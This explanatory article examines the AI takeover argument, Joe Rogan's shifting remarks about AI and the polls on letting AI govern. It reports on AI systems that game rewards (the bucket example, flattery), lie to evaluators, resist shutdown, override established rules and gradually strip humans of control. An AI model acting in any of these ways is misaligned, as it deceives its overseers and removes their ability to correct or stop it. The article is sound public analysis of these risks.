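# How Public Figures Outside the AI Field Respond to AI Takeover Arguments, and What That Shows About Public Opinion

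## What is the AI takeover argument, and who counts as an outsider to it?

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain power over human affairs that humans cannot take back. The argument that this could happen comes from a fairly small group of philosophers and computer scientists who for years wrote mostly for one another. Podcasters, senators, comedians, video makers and a British prince have since commented on it, some to mock it and some to pass it on, and pollsters have asked the public about it. Most of the evidence on how these people respond is American and dates from 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

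Two other terms come up often. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

### The argument in five steps

Versions differ in detail. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses six premises. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the case for general readers. The common core runs roughly like this:

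1. AI systems become more capable than people.
2. Training does not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Power and continued operation help with most goals.
4. A capable system with the wrong goals may therefore resist correction.
5. The resulting loss of control may be permanent.

The argument for step 1 is that nothing about the human level would stop AI from improving further. *The Problem*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares heads, cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of Go and could outplay every human three days later. The computer scientist Cal Newport heard Yudkowsky on Ezra Klein's podcast in late 2025 and was astonished that he never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport likened this to lecturing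 on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. A safety researcher replied in the comments that such a lecture would be sensible if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning one. Newport also cited the weakness of the coding models of the day, but that part of his argument is weaker now. By September 2026, Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, described a year of leaps in autonomy and in AI's ability to speed up AI research.

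Step 2 rests on how developers make modern AI. They train a system rather than writing goals into it line by line, a process MIRI compares to growing something, and the system may learn a stand-in for the intended goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Chatbot flattery is a more familiar example. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, training often rewarded flattery and left models with something like a drive to flatter, even when the user was at risk of psychosis.

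But Thorstad, a sceptic, thinks nobody has shown such slips growing to the size the argument requires. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the usual reply, that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it. Both sides would expect a chatbot to answer well, so the test doesn't settle much between them.

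Philosophers call step 3 instrumental convergence. Whether an agent's goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, it is more likely to succeed if it has resources and nobody switches it off. Bostrom, who gave the idea its standard form in 2012, paired it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Turner and several co-authors later proved a version of this. In their model, the power of a situation is roughly the future reward an agent can expect from it if it acts optimally, averaged over uncertainty about what the rewards are. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the possible states, at least as many favour the situation with more onward options as favour the one with fewer. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so under most arrangements the agent does better to avoid it. Thorstad responds with a thought experiment in which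 a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, replaces the single shutdown state. The same theorem then implies that most agents will enter the network and stay there, so either the danger is easy to fix or counting options is a bad guide to behaviour.

Thorstad's simpler objection is that money would help him with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because he cares about other things too. To get from "power is useful" to "AI will disempower humanity", one has to show that the system cares about almost nothing that would hold it back.

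"Just turn it off" is the objection to step 4. Turner replies that a system smarter than the person suggesting this would have thought of it too, and prepared. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Eric Drexler thinks this whole picture is a mistake. He argues in AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* (revised in January 2026) that people expect AI to preserve itself and resist limits because every intelligence they have met came out of biological evolution. This is an objection to step 3 as well.

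For a long time, there was little evidence on this point. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak. MIRI cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model with secret instructions from its training worked out, clumsily, when to lie to its evaluators. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 still concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might.

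Step 5 distinguishes a takeover from an accident because it makes the loss of control permanent. Engineers normally learn by trial and error, but they could not try again after human extinction. Someone might doubt this step because they expect smaller failures to give warning first. A few people accept that the outcome would be permanent but deny that it would be bad. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist".

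The charge that the takeover argument is all hype addresses the motives of the people who make it, not any of its five steps, and those people could be both self-interested and right. The charge also has a factual problem. Lovely reviewed the public statements of Big Tech's leaders and found that Musk was the only one then running such a firm who explicitly called AI an existential risk.

Insiders often summarize their view as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise, given the ones before it, and arrived at about 5% by 2070. In 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. MIRI's leaders say it is above 90% unless governments step in soon. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%, Musk at up to 20%, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic at over 10% within a decade.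 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which need not mean extinction.

These estimates have different deadlines and measure different things, so ranking people by them makes little sense. Even for one person the number varies. MIRI quotes Hinton at 10% over 20 years and elsewhere at more than 50%. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six premises an 80% chance ends up at about 26%, so it is possible to find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. Inside a lab, as Axios put it, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but outsiders tend to hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving those odds of disaster before takeoff.

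### Seizure, handover and misuse

The five steps describe AI systems seizing power. In a typical story, a system deceives its overseers, copies itself to other machines and blocks attempts to shut it down. But people who talk about AI "taking over" often mean something else. Sometimes they mean misuse, where people use AI as a tool to do harm, such as a terrorist designing a virus with a model's help. Sometimes they mean voluntary handover, where people choose to let AI make decisions for them. For example, a company might let an AI system pick its suppliers, investments and new staff because a rival did so and got faster.

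In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine how far handover could go without any AI scheming for power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers, whose share of US national income has been around 60% for over a century. If machines do the work, that need goes away, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want.

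Each of these delegations is voluntary in the sense that somebody approves it, but a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Together, these choices may lead to an outcome that nobody chose, though it might look like prosperity for a long while. Kulveit and colleagues say that building AI systems that do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, which makes it a separate problem from seizure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that enough disruption could cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it.

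There are small signs that people already defer to AI, though this is far from surrendering a government to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

The distinction between misuse and takeover affects what people want done. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, stresses misuse and wants the United States to race China to advanced AI, whereas people who fear an AI takeover tend to want everyone to stop. People easily shift from one concern to the other in public discussion. In a 2023 interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Google's Sundar Pichai described the downside of AI as humanity losing control of the technology. The presenter's voice-over then explained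 this to viewers as control over disinformation and fake images, which is a concern about misuse. Lovely, who recounts the exchange, could not tell whether the presenter was paraphrasing what Pichai said next or guessing.

### Who counts as an outsider

A public figure outside the field is someone with a large audience and no career in AI research or AI companies. This definition excludes Musk, who has the audience but runs an AI company. It also excludes Hinton and the heads of AI laboratories, such as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. These people helped to shape the argument or have money and reputation at stake in how others receive it, and listeners treat them as experts. Their statements matter here because outsiders quote, trust or mock them. Some people are harder to classify, such as Newport, a computer scientist with a popular podcast.

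By this definition, the physicist Stephen Hawking was an early example of an outsider. In December 2014 the BBC asked him about an upgrade to the technology he used to speak, and he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) already compared the scenario to the "Terminator" films. On 30 May 2023 Hinton, Altman, Amodei and many others, including leading people in the field, signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* that they hoped to widen what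 people could respectably discuss. But the statement contains none of the argument's five steps, so an outsider who accepted it was mostly trusting the people who signed it. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares instead made the argument at book length and in blunt language. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious messaging and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. A month later Prince Harry, Meghan Markle and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, at least for now, as reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation brought the subject to a far larger audience.

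### Framing, salience and elite cues

Framing is the choice of which cause, culprit, comparison and remedy to stress when presenting an issue. A butcher can label the same mince 80% lean or 20% fat, and most shoppers will like the first label better. The Boeing comparison and the Terminator are both frames. Researchers can test a frame by changing the wording and seeing how people's answers change. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, researchers varied how humanlike AI sounded in briefing packets, and participants read them and rated statements about humans losing control to AI.

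Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, which is different from what they believe about it. People with an old boiler believe it will fail some day, but it becomes their most important household problem only when it does. When the Center for AI Safety announced the 2023 statement, it cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. That result measures belief, and doesn't show whether any of them would change their vote over the issue or would have raised it unprompted.

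An elite cue is a signal from a trusted public figure that people use to form an opinion on an unfamiliar issue. For example, a voter who has never heard of a water bond on her ballot might look up her senator's recommendation and follow it. AI takeover is a very unfamiliar issue, so cues probably have some effect on what people think about it. But a cue works only if the listener trusts the speaker and doesn't already have a firm view, and whether this is true of a particular host and audience is a guess until someone measures it.

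For the same reason, a quotation from a host is good evidence of what an audience heard but weak evidence of what it thinks. Hosts often go along with a guest for hours and may lean the other way with the next one. Many listeners come for other topics; Joe Rogan's also tune in for comedians and cage fighters. Those who do come for AI are unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 50% beforehand, well above what similar surveys of the public had found, and 70% afterwards. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered theirs, while none of the self-described experts raised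 their estimates and 20% lowered them. So an event can shift newcomers' views, at least for an evening, but these newcomers had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk.

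## How has Joe Rogan moved between fearing AI and wanting it to govern?

Joe Rogan is a comedian and cage-fighting commentator who hosts The Joe Rogan Experience, the world's most popular podcast according to The Irish Times' *You don’t think Jesus Christ could return as AI?*. He has never worked in AI, but he discusses it with a wide range of guests, and some of his statements are hard to reconcile. In March 2026 he said he couldn't wait for AI to take over government. In September he called AI taking over the world horrifying, but in the same conversation he hoped it would run foreign policy and end war.

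Joe Rogan was alarmed about AI in the summer of 2025, hopeful in the spring of 2026, and both in September 2026. His remarks therefore don't show a steady shift from fear to enthusiasm or the reverse. Working out what he believes requires separating what he asserted from what he only asked, imagined or passed on from other people.

### From a "monster" to the second coming

In April 2024, Rogan suggested in a conversation with the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson that AI could become "God", according to Mind Matters' *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI* (2024).

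In June 2025 his concern was more practical. Congress was considering a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Rogan spent about twelve minutes of episode 2331 on AI safety, and the proposed ban astonished and appalled him. His reaction was not an obvious one, because he had supported Trump in 2024. After the election, the investor Marc Andreessen had come on the show to celebrate, partly because he opposed the Biden administration's attempts to regulate AI, and Rogan had seemed to agree with him.

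A month later Rogan interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Near the start Rogan said that "we're gonna have much better lives", that things would be cheaper and people would get along more easily. On its own this sounds optimistic, especially since he said "I think" just before it.

But in the cheerful lines, Rogan was reporting what people who have AI companies or belong to some AI group tell him. At the opening of The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2345*, he says that he gets "two very different responses" about the dangers of AI, depending on how much money people have in it. The unedited transcript makes this harder to see, because the transcription software seems to have heard the word "like" as "ai". Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* quotes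 him as saying that these people "all are like, it's going to be a net positive". Americans often use "are like" to introduce an imitation of somebody else. Yampolskiy also understood it that way, and answered by disputing what the company people believe.

Yampolskiy's answer was also too sweeping. He told Rogan that all of these people were on record as saying "this is going to kill us", with a 20 to 30 percent chance that humanity dies. Amodei's 25 percent estimate covers outcomes other than extinction as well, and few Big Tech leaders had publicly said anything similar. Rogan accepted the figure, said it was "pretty high", and pointed out that Yampolskiy's own estimate was more like 99.9 percent.

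Rogan gave his own views elsewhere in the episode, and they were much darker than the line about better lives. He recalled interviewing Sam Altman in late 2023 and complained that it had been like talking to a politician in a presidential campaign. According to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI’s Sam Altman Comes Across Like He’s Running*, he said Altman would leave the studio and keep creating a "monster that is going to destroy the human race", though he also called him a very nice guy. He said of the dangers of AI that "it must be confronted". Unlike these assertions, his remark that he would hide his abilities if he were an AI is only a supposition, but it shows that he had picked up one of the less obvious parts of the takeover argument, that a capable system might deceive the people testing it.

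Late in 2025 Rogan interviewed a very different guest, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. In the exchange quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never*, Rogan said he didn't assume that AI would do harm, but "the fear would be" that people would lose control and no longer be "the apex species on the planet". Huang said he thought that was extremely unlikely. He expected machines to break problems down and solve them, and to generate perhaps 90% of the world's knowledge within two or three years.

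Rogan asserted very little here, describing a fear without quite saying that he had it. Still, he raised loss of control with a man whose company profits from the AI boom, and the man answered with a prediction and little argument. A machine that produces most of the world's knowledge seems, if anything, like a reason to take step 1 of the takeover argument seriously.

Around the same time, Rogan said that artificial intelligence "could absolutely return as Jesus", with all of his powers. He asked what could be "more virgin than a computer", and said the AI would read people's minds, love them, and not care if they killed it, because it would go back to God. A columnist for The Irish Times quoted the remarks at length and called them ludicrous.

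Rogan imagined a system with enormous power and no reason to avoid being switched off, the opposite of what step 3 of the takeover argument predicts. If engineers knew how to build such a system, much of the disagreement about AI takeover would be over. He also gave it the fairly modest job of offering advice and showing people how to live. He began wishing for AI to hold office a few months later.

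### "President Perplexity"

Rogan's guest on 26 March 2026 was Dave Smith, a comic and political commentator. According to Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan*, they were using Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look into reports that the commerce secretary's former firm had explored buying rights to tariff refunds. Rogan interrupted himself to say that he loved AI, then said, "I can’t wait until it takes over government. It’s going to be awesome".

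Smith said he wasn't sure AI could do much worse than humans. Rogan gave a reason to think it would do better: "It's not going to be greedy." Smith added, "As long as it determines that human life is valuable." Rogan then asked whether any part of government was free of corruption, brought up insider trading in Congress, and concluded that nobody made sense "until AI comes along". He said President Perplexity would run the country "fairly and balanced".

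Rogan may not have meant all of this seriously. Rude Vulture describes the first remark as a joke, and the last one sounds like a play on Fox News's old slogan. His suggestion that Perplexity should be president also promotes a sponsor, whether or not he means it to. The episode notes for The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2474* (2026) list Perplexity first among the advertisers. Its founder, Aravind Srinivas, has also been a guest, and Joe Rogan Experience Review (2026), a podcast about Rogan's podcast, discussed the interview in early July.

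The complaint behind the joke seems sincere, though. Rogan told Smith that he had backed Trump in 2024 because he wanted a closed border and no wars. By the time of the episode, the United States was in a conflict with Iran, and Smith was arguing that the administration had barely tried to justify it. Rogan felt he hadn't got the peace Trump had promised. He also returned to the idea six months later, with a different guest and a more serious argument, which suggests it was more than a throwaway line.

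Rogan was still worried about AI. In another episode from the first half of 2026, he told Bob Lazar, who is famous for his claims about alien spacecraft, that "we're making a digital god" while curious people worry about looking like kooks. Lazar agreed that humans were making their own god. According to Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan on AI*, Rogan's main concern was how fast AI was developing. He also said that some engineers believe Claude and similar models are sentient. Andreessen returned to the show in May. According to the summary of Andreessen and Rogan (2026) in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he argued that AI would be overwhelmingly positive in the long run and that it augments human thinking more than it replaces it.

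### The "crazy hope" he told Carlo Rovelli

The physicist Carlo Rovelli came on Rogan's show in mid-September 2026. In the Prospect magazine profile *Carlo Rovelli's romantic pragmatism*, Hoskin presents him as believing it is not too late to turn back the Doomsday Clock, the symbol atomic scientists use to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. That belief may be why the conversation turned to war.

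Rogan told Rovelli he had a "crazy hope" that people would eventually "farm off" the tasks of government to AI, including "how we interact with other countries" (Scribner, 2026, *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, Axios). He knew this would terrify people, but he asked them to think of the "disastrous effects" of having humans do it. He then asked Rovelli to imagine every international military conflict ending instantly once AI governed the use of weapons. He also conceded, with an expletive, that "AI taking over our world" was horrifying.

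Here he asserted only that he has this hope and that humans have a terrible record. He asked Rovelli to imagine the end of all war but didn't predict it. Some of the coverage missed this distinction. In the summary attached to *Joe Rogan hopes artificial intelligence will take over government, military decisions* (Womack, Fox News, 2026), Rogan says that AI "should govern foreign policy", which is a recommendation. *Rogan Says AI Gives Him 'Crazy Hope.'* (International Business Times, 2026) was closer, with a headline in which he wonders whether an AI-led world would end all wars. Axios's headline summed up his idea as "Let AI take over", which described his hope with the phrase he had used for what horrified him.

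The record of war is a good reason to want something better than human rulers, but it isn't evidence that AI would be better, because AI has no record of running a country's foreign policy. The failures of human rulers therefore don't justify putting an untested AI in charge, particularly if people could never remove it.

Rogan had tried to fill this gap in March by saying that AI would not be greedy. AI may not want luxuries, but step 3 of the takeover argument applies even to a system with no appetites. Smith's condition that AI must value human life was closer to the real difficulty, since developers do not yet know how to guarantee this.

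### Is it a contradiction?

On a charitable reading, Rogan's hope and fear in the conversation with Rovelli are consistent. He hopes people will choose to hand work over to a machine, and he fears that a machine will take over by force. Similarly, a man who puts his daughter in charge of the family firm can still be horrified by the thought of her forcing him out.

Rogan doesn't seem to have worked this out, though. In March he was happy for AI to "take over" government, and in September he used the same verb for something horrifying. He also told Rovelli that people would find the handover terrifying. The simpler reading is that he is ambivalent about a single prospect. He likes the idea of AI in charge when he thinks about politicians, but not when he thinks about AI. That isn't a contradiction either, since people can both want and fear the same thing, as many do with surgery.

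The more serious problem is that the handover he describes would have to be very extensive. If the United States alone let an AI run its foreign policy, other countries could keep fighting each other. To end every war at once, an AI (or several that cooperated) would need authority over every army and a way to stop any government that wanted its weapons back. By then, people would have given AI power that they could not reclaim. That is an AI takeover by the usual definition, even though it began with consent, which matters much less once people can't withdraw it.

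Safety researchers raise this objection to handover in general, and Rogan had heard it himself. In the July 2025 interview, Yampolskiy told him that an AI would have no need to turn on people quickly. It could become more useful, teach people to rely on it, and wait until "we'll surrender control without ever voting on it", as Gizmodo quoted him. Yampolskiy compared this to how people stopped memorising phone numbers once their phones did it for them. In time, he said, a person becomes "a kind of biological bottleneck" and the system shuts them out of decisions. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments keep serving their citizens partly because they need soldiers, and an AI that fought or prevented all wars would remove that need.

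In September 2026, the same month as the Rovelli conversation, Yampolskiy also said on The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, no matter how advanced the AI gets or who hacks it. He thinks no complex software has ever met that standard, so he wants a permanent ban and considers a pause insufficient. Human governments fail all the time, which is Rogan's complaint, but people can usually replace a bad one eventually. If an AI controlled all the weapons, its first serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

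This reply is strongest against a superintelligence, and Rogan didn't say how capable his AI governor would be. Yampolskiy is also far more certain of disaster than most researchers who worry about takeover. A modest system that advised a president would be easy to switch off if its advice was bad. Scribner notes that the US government already uses AI in making policy and in military operations, with people in the chain of command still answerable for the results. But humans still decide whether to go to war under that arrangement, so it does little to bring about the peace Rogan hopes for. It's hard to see how an AI government could stop humans from fighting and still be easy to reverse, because people would have to give up their veto to get that peace, and without the veto they could not undo the handover.

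Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for more human control over AI, had a different objection. She told Fox News Digital that "AI is a tool, not a governing authority". She argued that AI systems have no soul, conscience or moral judgment and "no accountability to the American people", so humans must always make decisions about war, foreign policy and constitutional rights.

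Kremer's point would hold even if the AI were wise, peaceful and easy to unplug. She objects to AI having authority at all, whereas Yampolskiy's concern is what happens when people want it back. Her line about tools is hard to reconcile with the takeover argument if it is read as a statement of fact, because people don't fear that ordinary tools will take over. It makes more sense as a rule about the role people should allow AI to have.

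Rogan's conversation with Smith suggests he might answer Kremer that the accountability she wants to protect has already failed. He voted for no wars, there was a war, and he could not name a part of government that wasn't corrupt. But a broken promise shows that accountability is weak, not that it's absent. Rogan can vote against the politicians who let him down and complain about them to millions of listeners, and they have some reason to care about both. President Perplexity would not respond to votes or complaints unless someone had designed it to.

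### Three explanations for the swings

By the end of September Rogan was frightened again. In a conversation with the comedian Sam Morril, he compared AI to George Orwell's *1984* "on steroids", then to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. According to West (2026), in *Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*, he said "I think we’re in trouble". He said people consider the problem manageable while AI systems are only breaking into websites, then asked, "but what about when they take over the power grid?"

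*1984* is an odd choice because the novel is about a government that watches everyone. That suggests a fear of the state misusing AI, but a sentence later Rogan had moved on to machines that seize power. The choice is also odd because only a couple of weeks earlier he had hoped that AI would take over the work of government.

Perhaps Rogan tends to agree with whichever guest he is talking to. He used his most violent language about AI with Yampolskiy, who expects it to kill everyone, and he praised AI government to Smith, who already thought humans were governing badly. West also places the conversation with Morril after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the news may have influenced Rogan as much as Morril did.

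But this explanation predicts that Rogan would avoid talking about loss of control with Huang, and he brought it up. He should also have become less enthusiastic about AI government when Smith added his condition about human life, but he went on to nominate Perplexity for president. His anger about the ten-year ban also went against what he had heard from Andreessen. Guests do seem to influence the subject, which was corruption with a political comic and war with a physicist who worries about the Doomsday Clock, but there is much less evidence that they determine what Rogan thinks about it.

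Distrust of human rulers is a better explanation, at least for Rogan's hope that AI will govern. Both times he asked for AI government, he was complaining about how people had used power, and the first time was after the conflict with Iran had disappointed him. This distrust also explains some of his fear. It bothered him that Altman talked like a politician and, Rogan thought, hid what he was building.

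The distrust theory doesn't easily explain why Rogan was appalled in June 2025 when Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Someone who had given up on government should not have minded much. One could reply that he trusts state governments more than Washington, or that he trusts AI companies even less than either, but these explanations are added after the fact to save the theory. Another problem is that a person who distrusts the powerful ought to ask who would own the AI that governs him. The columnist in The Irish Times made this point about the second coming, in which Christ would return as the property of a large corporation, and it applies equally to an AI president named after a search company. The theory would be seriously weakened if Rogan had called for AI government while he was pleased with the humans in charge. His remarks about God and Jesus came before his complaints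 to Smith, but they weren't about who should govern.

The remaining possibility is that he thinks AI will end up in charge whatever anyone does. His choice of words often suggests this. He couldn't wait *until* AI took over, nobody made sense *until* it came along, and humans were already making the digital god. This would explain why his hope never replaced his fear. Someone who is sure that AI will take over may dread it one day and look forward to it the next, without having learned anything new about it.

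Rogan also told Yampolskiy's listeners and his own that the danger must be confronted, and he wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI. Both positions count against the theory that he thinks the outcome is fixed, although he might believe that AI is certain to arrive and that people can still influence the terms. A call to stop building superintelligence would be stronger evidence against the theory. Yampolskiy gave him the argument for stopping in July 2025, and Rogan took up the fear, but he doesn't ask anyone to stop in any of these remarks.

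The explanations based on distrust and inevitability are compatible, and together they fit the dates of his remarks better than either does alone. But the evidence is thin. It consists of about ten remarks over two and a half years, from a man who talks for up to three hours at a time, and reporters chose them mostly because they were startling. This selection favours theories on which his views change sharply, because any calmer opinions he has about AI would not have made the news.

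## Does the public share the wish to let AI govern?

The public mostly does not share this wish, though the result depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Support for AI government ranges from about 4% to just over half. The high figures come from polls that asked people to judge a proposal to give politicians' power to an AI, and the low ones from polls that also let people choose a smaller role for it. So some people share Joe Rogan's hope that AI will take over government, but far fewer do when they are offered a milder option.

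### Half of Europe or 4% of America

The best-known figure, now rather old, comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, which reported that 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some of their national members of parliament with an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Support reached 66% in Spain and over 60% among Europeans aged 25 to 34, while most people over 55 were opposed. In China 75% liked the idea, and in the United States 60% disliked it.

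In its key findings, IE described this as support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", which goes too far. The question didn't say how many seats the algorithm would get, so someone who only thinks parliament is too big could have agreed. It also presupposed that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which is what people worried about AI takeover doubt. The published results have no "don't know" category, although most people had presumably never considered the matter. The sample was 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). That is about 250 per country on average, so the national rankings are rough.

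Two years earlier, only one in four Europeans had said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The two questions were too different to show a trend, so the results don't establish that support doubled.

The gap is even wider in American figures from 2025. In June, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 2,505 adults how much of a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Sixty percent wanted it to play no role, 23% a small one and 4% a big one, while 13% weren't sure. Only two of the ten uses of AI in the survey were less popular: advising people about their faith in God and judging whether two people could fall in love.

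Less than five months later, Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) reported a very different result. Rasmussen asked 1,496 likely voters under 40 about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy. Of those voters, 41% supported it and 49% opposed it.

Some of the gap may be due to age, since Pew surveyed adults of all ages. But Rasmussen's wording probably explains much of it. Before asking the question, Rasmussen told people that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials and politicians, then asked them to suppose that AI would continue to improve. Respondents were therefore comparing disappointing politicians with a better AI than any they had used, and they had no option to give AI only a small role.

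A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, gives another reason to doubt that youth explains most of it. As part of its international Global Dialogues series, the group asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, while 49.7% preferred to decide for themselves with an AI helping them to understand the issues. The project warns that its sample, which it recruited online, doesn't represent any nation. But 67% of respondents were under 35, so dislike of computers among elderly people probably doesn't explain why so few wanted an AI to decide.

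### Advising, running services, deciding policy and commanding force

"Letting AI govern" can mean at least four levels of delegation. An AI can advise the people who decide, for example by summarising a bill. It can run services, such as checking benefit claims under rules that humans wrote. It can decide policy, which includes writing those rules. Or it can command soldiers and weapons.

Results differ between surveys mostly because the questions are worded differently. Comparing answers within one survey is safer, although its questions also differ from one another.

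| Survey | Smaller delegation | Larger delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US adults | 70% want at least a small role for AI in finding benefits fraud | 27% want at least a small role in governing the country |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries | 49.7% want AI to help them understand issues while they decide | 3.7% want AI to decide for them |
| Rasmussen Reports, US likely voters under 40 | 41% support AI control of most public policy | 35% support AI control of the world's largest militaries |
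| IE University, Europeans | About a third prefer AI to a civil servant for decisions on welfare payments or visas | 51% favour giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm |

In the first two surveys, support for using AI fell steeply when the task moved from help or routine work to policy. Pew's respondents were happy for software to look for cheats, a job that has a clear goal and doesn't change the rules. They were much less willing to let it help decide how to run the country.

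The IE result is the opposite, which is strange because a member of parliament has more power than a visa officer. One explanation is that people had to choose between a human and an AI for the visa decision, whereas a parliament could include both. Another is that people worry more about decisions that affect them personally. Someone might accept an algorithm as one of hundreds of members of parliament but not want one to decide whether she can work abroad.

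Even when AI only gives advice, people may be keener on AI that helps them than on AI that helps their politicians. In the Global Dialogues survey, 47.8% wanted AI assistance with decisions about spending local taxes, against 28% who wanted human assistance. But when Pew asked Americans to imagine learning that a candidate had used AI to write a speech they liked, 71% said they would think less favourably of the candidate. The two surveys had very different samples, so this comparison is tentative.

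Public resistance to AI rule may persist even if AI gets better. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. A popular explanation was that humans should make the decisions because humans have to live with them. This resembles Amy Kremer's objection to Rogan's idea, that AI shouldn't have authority however well it would use it. But *Democracy and AI*, another of the project's publications, reports that a sizeable minority, 28%, agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

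Understanding a decision can also make it easier to accept. In a randomised experiment, 181 people encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Exploring a visualisation built around people's own accounts of their experiences increased their trust in the outcome and their sense that it was legitimate. This supports using technology to explain collective decisions, but it doesn't show that people would accept an AI making them.

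There is much less evidence about public support for AI control of military force. Rasmussen asked about giving an AI authority over all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war, which is close to what Rogan asked Carlo Rovelli to imagine. 35% were in favour and 56% against. Support was only six points lower than for AI control of policy, a surprisingly small drop for such a large step. But respondents were told the intended benefit and nothing about whether anyone could take the weapons back.

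### Does distrust of politicians explain the support?

Rogan's enthusiasm for AI government seems to come largely from disgust with human rulers, and the people who publish these surveys often explain their results the same way. Oscar Jonsson of IE University linked the 2021 result to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, the free-market think tank behind the Rasmussen poll, told The Washington Times (2025) that young voters "overwhelmingly believe the current system is failing them economically and politically".

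The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But while 55% trust the chatbots, only about 34% trust the companies that make them, which is a problem for anyone who wants a company's AI to govern.

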